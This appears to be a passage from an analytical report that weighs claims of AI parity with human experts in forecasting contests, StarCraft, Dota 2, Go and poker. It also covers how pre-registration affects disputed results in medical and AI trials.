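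The claim of parity came before any of these dates. In early July, Alexander (2026) argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters, based partly on reports of large trading profits from the founders of AI forecasting companies. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute responded with its own data in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

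The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the comparison with the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

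A high p-value can come from a small gap or from noisy data. A p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.23 standard errors, so the 95% interval includes true gaps almost ten times as large in the same direction and more than seven times as large in the opposite direction. The institute did not say how small a gap must be to count as parity.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and that 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data.

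Its post listed several caveats. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. The rankings could change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Any AI system that matches its forecasters threatens its business. The company holds the trademark on the word "Superforecaster" and is also building its own AI forecasting tools. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes four main criticisms.

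The human baseline is two years old, so the AI systems and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. Superforecasters may also have improved since then, for example by using AI. The baseline's age alone does not put them at a disadvantage, because they answered questions that were open at the time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, and invites the leading AI companies to take part.

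Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although its own research found that teams forecast better than individuals. The complaint is only partly right. About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. The median of about eight people is also a pooled forecast. But a superforecasting team would normally have much more than a few days for discussion, and the superforecasters could not keep updating their forecasts as events developed.

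The third criticism is that the questions suit machines. Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions because a database can largely settle them. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. If people have an advantage on those questions, ForecastBench would understate it. Good Judgment says AI has not matched its forecasters in client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores.

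The last criticism is that AI systems may copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues had reported this themselves. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 26 of its 122 forecasts exactly matched the price. Since prices are usually accurate, a model can score well by copying them without making its own forecasts.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast of a widely expected event is weak evidence of superior judgment.

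### What a copied price would score

In August 2026 a forum author writing as Dominus published *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. *The Copier Line* tested whether AI systems or superforecasters beat the market price that both had seen, whereas the institute had tested whether the AI systems matched the superforecasters.

ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. For a market question score, the formula is:

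index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

Here C is the average difficulty of the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. But forecasters see a price that is ten days old and slightly less accurate, so one who copied it would have an index of 70.9.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
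|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, shown the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price (median) | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the institute's test models did little better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Giving them the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still. Three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copies the market price.

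Dominus then tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries might be as good as the price, and that about two of those would look significantly better by chance alone.

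Dominus nonetheless considers the uncorrected results for these two worth reporting, because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for ranking first among hundreds of entries on largely the same questions, a result that luck helped produce.

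The superforecasters' lead over the market price is based on 57 questions. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of about one point when summed over all the questions. Four questions could account for that difference if the market price was 50% on each and the superforecasters were almost certain and right.

Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, so Cassi led by 0.0047. Given the confidence intervals in Dominus, the true difference could be anything from a deficit of about 0.020 to a lead of about 0.029. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the overall gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Cassi's first place on market questions therefore doesn't show that it forecasts them better than superforecasters do.

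Dominus also notes that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had cited the April figure as evidence of a commanding lead over the best AI system, which had 75.8. By August, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters.

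| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C, the average difficulty of market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for the price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The fall came entirely from C, which rose by 37% as harder questions resolved and lowered everybody's index. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, even though their adjusted score did not change. Comparing an AI system's August index with the humans' April index therefore shows progress that did not happen. Adjusted scores avoid this problem, and Dominus recommends publishing them along with the score for copying the price.

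New human forecasts would settle much of this dispute. The institute promised another round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in mid-November, still cites the July post as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs the kind of contest that Good Judgment wants, but with different people. Its "Pros" are paid forecasters with excellent records on its platform. Hatch says they are good but are not Superforecasters, a title that requires certification by Good Judgment.

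Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the season from January to April 2026. Bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, chosen at random apart from some scheduling limits. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. They may have had slightly fresher news than Pros who had answered earlier.

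Metaculus combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. On yes-or-no questions, the team forecast was the median. It then gave the bot team a head-to-head score on each question. When the answer is yes, the score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

When the answer is no, the same formula uses the probabilities of "no". Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros give an event a 90% chance, the bots give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −11.8.

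| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome that occurred about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. For example, if the Pros gave it 70%, the bots would have given it about 57%. With an average of −1.25, the bots would have given it about 69%.

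Good Judgment's July reply quoted Metaculus as saying that its Pros had beaten AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That fairly described most of the earlier seasons, but not the spring season, whose results were published in September.

### One tournament, several verdicts

The spring data support different headlines, depending on how an analyst summarises them.

| Measure | Result | Who was ahead |
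|---|---|---|
| Average head-to-head score | −1.25 | Pros, by less than chance could explain |
| Share of questions won | Pros 64% | Pros |
| Ranking of individuals | Pros took nine of the top ten places | Pros |
| Yes-or-no questions | −2.51 | Pros |
| Multiple-choice questions | −5.02 | Pros |
| Numeric questions | +3.47 | Bots |

The Pros won about 63 of the 99 questions. A fair coin would land heads that often less than 1% of the time, so their lead in questions won is hard to attribute to luck. Their lead in points could be luck, because the bots often won by larger margins, which narrowed the gap.

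The logarithm in the scoring formula makes this possible. For example, the Pros might give each of 20 unlikely events a 2% chance, and the bots might give each a 10% chance. If exactly one event happens, the bots gain 161 points on that question and lose 8.5 points on each of the other 19. The Pros win 95% of the questions, but the two sides finish less than a point apart in total. Since 5% of the events happened, the bots' estimates were a little too high and the Pros' were too low.

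The rankings of individuals favour the Pros partly because they leave out the benefit of pooling forecasts. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, much worse than the team of ten bots. Metaculus also ranked individuals by total points, so missing questions tended to lower a forecaster's rank. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By average points, it would have been fifth among the top 20.

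The results by question type are less reliable, since only nine questions were multiple-choice. On numeric questions, the bots may also have had a technical advantage. Forecasters have to spread probability over all possible values, which people do by clicking on a screen while bots submit exact figures through software. Some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasting. Metaculus changed the format of the questions where it found this happening, and it advises readers not to put much weight on the results by question type.

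### How Metaculus chose the ten bots

If Metaculus had used the same 99 questions to pick the ten best of the 173 spring bots and to compare those ten with the Pros, the bots' good luck on those questions would have counted as skill.

The effect can be several times the Pros' actual lead of 1.25. If all 173 bots were equally good, and luck typically moved a bot's average by 4 points either way, a realistic amount for 99 questions, the ten with the highest scores would look about 8 points better than they were.

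Metaculus chose its bot team using the roughly 200 questions that only bots had answered. Luck on those questions would not help a bot on the other 99, which the Pros also answered. The Pros had earned their places on earlier questions, so both sides had to qualify before the contest began.

The size of the bot team is another choice that affects the result. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and a team of four had the highest score. Reporting only the team of four would have brought back some of the luck that using separate questions had removed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the team of ten scored −0.26 in the next season, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because it gave the many weak bots the same weight as the few strong ones. The "AI" in the headline could therefore be level with the Pros or clearly behind them, depending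 on the team size.

### "No significant difference" and "equal"

The summer score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is not stronger evidence that bots and Pros are equal. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval from about −6.5 to 6.0, wider than the spring interval. The change between the seasons was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784). Comparing the published p-values for the two seasons also makes the change look bigger than it was, because the spring report's 0.247 is one-sided and would be about 0.49 in two-sided form.

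In late 2024 the bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, but the confidence interval extended just above zero, so the difference was again not statistically significant. The Pros clearly won the next two seasons, with leads about twice as large. Metaculus wrote that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

Whether the spring result counts as a tie depends on the margin. The interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, falls just within a margin of 5 points, which corresponds to the bots forecasting between about 67% and 74% where the Pros forecast 70%. It does not fall within a margin of 3 points, and the summer interval falls within neither. Neither margin is obviously wrong, but Metaculus did not set one in advance, and anyone who sets one now already knows which will produce a tie for spring.

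The bots climbed further in the individual rankings in summer. The Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine, and only four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

### From "likely parity" to "equal or beat"

In November 2026 Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cited the ForecastBench post, which had claimed only that parity was likely, and the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament separate from the contests between bots and Pros.

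The Cup results are impressive but hard to interpret. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Cup then under way. A year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind. However, he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

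A bot's rank in the Cup also depends on which people it is ranked against. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that finished 37th in the summer 2025 Cup. That put it in the top 7% of all 551 entrants, but in the bottom third of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Many entrants answer only a few questions, and a bot can outrank them just by answering every question.

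Alexander has good reason to limit his claim to traditional questions. Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and in November experts there still thought the best superforecasters were ahead. These questions matter to governments because they concern the consequences of decisions.

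Parity also doesn't mean that either side is accurate. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of the most famous open problems in mathematics) that year. He lists this among several cases in which both underestimated the speed of AI progress.

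## What did victories over champion players show?

Games avoid several of the problems that made claims about scans and forecasts hard to check. The rules decide who won, so nobody has to trust a panel's labels or wait years for follow-up. There is no answer key to leak, and developers can have a program play thousands of games against other programs. In the Atari tests, programs only had to beat a score that a person had set earlier, but in the four cases below, people played against the program itself.

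Disputes arose anyway, because the rules of a game determine who won but not whether the contest was a fair test of skill, or whether the winner would keep winning once its opponents had studied it. Champions also can't play an unlimited number of games, as programs can against each other. The best-known StarCraft and Dota matches below totaled 13 games.

| Game and program | Claim | Choice in dispute | What further tests showed |
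|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Beat two professionals 10–0 | The program needed no camera and could act in very fast bursts | Under tighter limits, it ranked above 99.8% of players but not above the best |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Players could use only 17 of 117 characters | It won 99.4% of public games, but a few teams beat it more than once |
| Go, KataGo | Plays far better than any person | Whether opponents play normally or look for its weaknesses | Opponents trained to beat it won most games, and an amateur copied them |
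| Poker, Pluribus | Beat professionals at six-player poker | One-sided or two-sided test | A second experiment also favoured the program |

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A human player's screen shows only part of the map in detail, so the player has to keep choosing where to look and what to click.

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against each of two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), and won all ten. DeepMind's announcement the next month, *AlphaStar* (2019), described the games as played "under professional match conditions". But all ten used the same map and only one of the game's three races, Protoss, and TLO normally plays Zerg.

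AlphaStar also read the properties of every visible unit directly from the game, without having to move a camera. Like human players, it could not see parts of the map outside its units' vision, but it could follow several battles at once.

The other dispute was about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which suggested that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later DeepMind clarified that the way TLO used his keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

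An average can hide such bursts. A program that makes 125 actions in five seconds of fighting and 155 in the other 55 seconds averages 280 per minute, but its rate during the fight is 1,500 per minute. A few seconds of fighting can decide a game, so the peak rate matters more than the average.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera as people do, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. DeepMind still argued that strategy explained the earlier wins, because the camera version had reached almost the same rating in internal tests. One game can't settle whether DeepMind was right, especially since the camera version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the league of agents that produced MaNa's earlier opponents, and MaNa had by then played five games against AlphaStar.

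Later experiments give each side some support. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) tested versions trained only to imitate people against "elite", one of the game's built-in computer opponents. These versions won 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one. But when the researchers relaxed the speed limit and trained new agents, those agents were slightly weaker, perhaps because they practised fast fighting at the expense of strategy.

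The same paper, published in *Nature* in October 2019, makes a narrower claim than the January announcement. AlphaStar now used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and its peak speeds were well below its human opponents'. TLO, who had joined the project, approved the conditions. AlphaStar played all three races under anonymous accounts on the game's official European server, where it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

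| Race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

AlphaStar lost nearly a third of these games because the server matches players with opponents of similar skill. A rating accounts for the opponents' strength, so it is a better measure of skill than the win rate.

Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got a rating of 6,334, higher than any of AlphaStar's three ratings. By their formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss version and 81% against the Zerg one. Each AlphaStar rating is based on only 30 games and is uncertain by at least 250 points either way, so the Protoss version may have been as good as TLO or better. The data do not show that the Protoss version could beat the best professionals.

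The StarCraft II program ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, so up to about 135 players could have ranked above it. Scientific American's headline, *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, is therefore too strong, though the line beneath it says the program beat "all but the very best humans".

Anonymity also protected AlphaStar from opponents who might have prepared for it. Vinyals and colleagues say their test does not directly measure how well the program would perform under repeated play. They stopped an earlier round of testing after players worked out which account was AlphaStar's. In DeepMind's October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa praised the new limits but said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

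### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and the choice of heroes affects the whole game. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

Two wins are weak evidence by themselves, since a team with an even chance in each game would win the first two a quarter of the time. The rules were also simpler than usual. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and that OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit.

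The restriction greatly reduces what a player has to know. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million different pairings of two five-hero teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. Both sides played under the same rules, but OpenAI Five had trained for ten months on the reduced game, while OG's experience came from the full one. The match therefore shows that the program could beat the champions at a restricted version of Dota 2. It might have learned the full game with more training, but the match did not test that.

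OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People often quit when they were losing, and sometimes before a game had properly begun, so Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the program. Leaving those games out lowers the win rate only to 99.0%, so this choice hardly matters, unlike the restriction on heroes.

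The 99.4% figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. It is the share of games the program won, but Berner and colleagues write in one place that the program defeated 99.4% of human players, and Vinyals and colleagues say much the same. The share of teams that never beat the program was 99.1%. The difference is small here, but it would be large if a few dedicated teams had played most of the games.

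Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so 13 of the wins were repeats. Luck is unlikely to explain this. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game and played about two games, the average, the expected number of repeat wins would be well below one. Some of these teams may have been very strong, but Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them.

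Berner and colleagues soon trained a new version of OpenAI Five, called Rerun, from scratch in two months. It won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions, so that earlier version was far from the best possible player. But these results don't show whether Rerun would have resisted the tactics that some human teams had discovered, because a program can become stronger against most opponents and keep the same weakness.

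### Go: average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a program always beats 999 of 1,000 possible opponents and always loses to the last one. It wins 99.9% of games against opponents picked at random, but none if it plays only the last one. If the others learn that opponent's method, the program's average strength falls too.

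The top programs for the board game Go are clearly stronger, on average, than human players. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, which gives professionals a two-stone head start and still wins about 90% of games. KataGo, a free program that many professionals use to analyse their games, also plays far better than any person in normal games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for the worst-case performance of KataGo, a Go program. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned only how to beat KataGo, not how to play well in general. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The second program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning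 at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the group, sometimes until the move before.

The strength of a Go program depends on how many positions it examines before each move. When KataGo examined 4,096, it was already much stronger than the best people, but it lost 97% of games to the trained opponent. When it examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

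KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but the program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. A win over KataGo therefore does not show that the winner is better at Go than KataGo.

People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the trained program's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of records on the project's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, a different program. His wins became widely known in February 2023, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* described him as one level below the top amateur rank. Wang and colleagues report that he won even after giving a bot a nine-stone head start, though a human professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

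KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it would beat any person who plays normally, and its weakness went unnoticed through about three years of heavy public use. But it is not superhuman if the word means that no person can beat it. A human expert who lost a game to this trick would probably avoid it in the next one, while a fixed copy of KataGo would lose to it again.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions like those in which it had been losing. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a later version that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, however, Wang and colleagues' program won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

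Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each one. The first was newer versions of KataGo that had practised more of these positions. The second was another copy of KataGo, put through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The third was a Go program built with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame.

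| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, since new attacks generally took more training and won less often than attacks on the undefended program. None of them removed the weakness, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. The winner can also depend on how much the defender searches. One new opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round version when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Testing only that opponent at 4,096 positions would have made the defence look successful, but a different opponent still won 42% of games when the defender examined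 16 times as many.

Later Go systems keep getting stronger on average, but every version that Tseng and colleagues attacked lost to a newly trained opponent far weaker than itself at ordinary Go.

### Poker: one-sided and two-sided tests

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can, in principle, guarantee that it will not lose on average, whatever its opponent does. It can do this by following its part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, that means always choosing at random. The guarantee does not extend to games with more players, so for six-player poker Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong people in practice.

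The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em over 12 days in 2019. In each hand it faced five professionals from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind is a compulsory bet made at the start of each hand, so with a big blind of $100, Pluribus would win $4.80 per hand on average.

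The 48 is partly adjusted for luck, so it is not a count of the chips that Pluribus won. Luck with the cards affects poker results so much that skill may take a very large number of hands to show, so Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a variance reduction method that removes some of the luck.

Suppose that in a simplified game, a player is equally likely to get good cards, which win $10 on average, or bad cards, which lose $10 on average. Better or worse play then moves the result by about $3 either way. Subtracting $10 from every result with good cards and adding $10 to every result with bad cards does not change the long-run average, because the two corrections cancel out. But it reduces the typical spread of the results from about $10.40 to $3, so reaching a given precision takes about a twelfth as many hands.

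AIVAT makes more elaborate corrections of this kind, and it relies on knowing exactly how the program would play every hand. Researchers don't know that about people, so Brown and Sandholm could not apply it to the professionals or determine any individual professional's win rate with statistical significance. Variance reduction doesn't favour the program, because the corrections average zero whether it plays well or badly.

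The disputed choice is between a one-sided and a two-sided significance test. The measured win rate is 48 / 25 = 1.92 standard errors above zero. If Pluribus were only breaking even, chance would produce a result at least this far above zero about 2.7% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value, which Brown and Sandholm give as 0.028, probably because they worked from unrounded figures. A two-sided test also counts results at least as far below zero, which doubles the p-value to about 0.055. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is therefore significant only in the one-sided test. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to 97 thousandths of a big blind, which just includes zero.

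Brown and Sandholm had a good reason to use a one-sided test. They claimed that Pluribus was profitable, and either a tie or a heavy loss would have refuted that claim. Non-inferiority tests, like those used for the prostate cancer system, also use only one end of the confidence interval.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a win is significant if it is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.96 in a two-sided test. Medical researchers who use one-sided tests therefore often lower the threshold to 2.5%, which Pluribus would narrowly have missed. Analysts also have to choose the test before they see the results. If an analyst would have declared the professionals the winners had they been ahead by the same amount, the analyst is running two one-sided tests and would declare a winner 10% of the time when neither side is better.

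The choice matters less because of a second experiment, in which two other professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus that could not collude.

| | Pluribus's winnings per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Standard error | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | About 0.055 |
| Against Ferguson and Elias together | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
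| Against Elias | 40 | 22 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Against Ferguson | 25 | 20 | 0.107 | 0.21 |

The combined result against Ferguson and Elias is significant under either a one-sided or a two-sided test. If the two experiments are treated as independent tests of the same claim and weighted by their precision, Pluribus's average win rate is about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 13 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.005. The stricter two-sided test therefore supports the claim that Pluribus was ahead of these professionals, although the first experiment alone would not have been enough to establish it.

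Facebook AI, where Brown worked and whose parent company paid the players, wrote that "superhuman" commonly means beating people, including elite professionals, in the long run. Twelve days is short by that standard. Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to its opponents. Each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could follow each player's habits, but they took turns at the table and had at most 10,000 hands to find a weakness. The experiments do not show whether they would have found one with more practice, as some Dota 2 teams did.

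## Can pre-registration, or running every reasonable analysis, settle a disputed claim?

Pre-registration can show that analysts chose their rules before they knew the results, and running every reasonable analysis can show which rules the verdict depends on. Neither method can establish which comparison matters, so even a carefully registered study can test an AI system against the wrong people.

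### What to fix, and when

Researchers usually pre-register a study by filing a dated entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which anyone can later compare with the published paper. For a contest between an AI system and experts, the entry has to cover every choice that could change the winner. A team testing software on mammograms might write:

| Choice | Example entry | What the entry rules out |
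|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | The average of 40 radiologists drawn at random from the screening programme | Reporting only the weaker readers |
| Conditions | Earlier scans available, no time limit, each reader alone | Excluding readers afterwards for being too fast or too slow |
| Reference standard | Biopsy, or two years of follow-up without cancer | Switching to a panel's labels |
| Outcome encoding | "Unsure" counts as a positive call | Recounting the unsure answers |
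| Aggregation rule | Difference in sensitivity at the readers' average specificity | Picking the most flattering measure |
| Margin | 3 percentage points | Choosing a margin just wide enough |
| Model version | Version 2.1, with its cut-off set on other hospitals' scans | Testing several versions and reporting the best |
| Stopping rule | 10,000 women, with one safety check after 5,000 | Recruiting until the result becomes significant |

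The team can experiment freely on old cases first, as Halawi and colleagues did when they picked the conditions for their forecasting test. It registers its plan before the first radiologist reads a test case. After collecting the data, it runs the planned analysis, reports every registered result and labels anything extra as exploratory. If it has to change the plan, it publishes the change with a date and a reason.

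Pre-registration offers less protection in tests on stored images than in drug trials, because a developer can run a model on archived scans in an afternoon, see the score and then register a plan. Readers could not tell this from the time stamp. In a drug trial, nobody can know how patients will respond before they take the drug. It is safer for an independent group to hold the test cases and run the model once, after the plan is public. Forecasting tests can avoid the problem by using questions about future events.

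Pre-registration also constrains only the choices that the plan covers. Schoenegger and colleagues registered their main forecasting comparison but not the margin they used to claim equality.

### Do registered studies get different results?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

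Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Because the change affected every trial at once, its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Better ordinary heart care had left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The comparison treatments had not become tougher, though, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

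A plan also has little effect if nobody compares it with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the plans and papers for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They accepted any change that a paper declared. They found discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). Only 76% of the planned main outcomes were correctly reported as main outcomes, and papers added an average of more than five undeclared outcomes each. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

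Other audits have found the same practice. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, 55% of 292 German trials changed a main outcome after the study began, and 23% made a major change. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals had a major mismatch, most often because the researchers measured the outcome at a different time than planned.

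Changes to a trial's planned outcomes tend to favour positive findings, though some are improvements, for instance when new evidence shows that an outcome was badly chosen. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe an audit in which 54 of the 82 major discrepancies that could be checked (66%) favoured a significant result. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 389 trials, and the 130 that had changed a main outcome reported effects 16% larger than the rest. Those 130 trials may also differ in other ways, so the changes may not explain the whole gap.

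Prieto and colleagues also describe a trial that researchers reanalysed using eight definitions of the same outcome, bleeding. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. The common changes they list include replacing an average with the share of patients who reach a threshold. An analyst who compares AI with experts makes the same choice between reporting an average score and reporting the share of scores that reach a pass mark.

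According to *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, researchers disclosed the results of only 41 of 136 registered trials of AI in health care within three years of finishing them. The registry entries at least let readers know that the other 95 trials exist.

### MASAI

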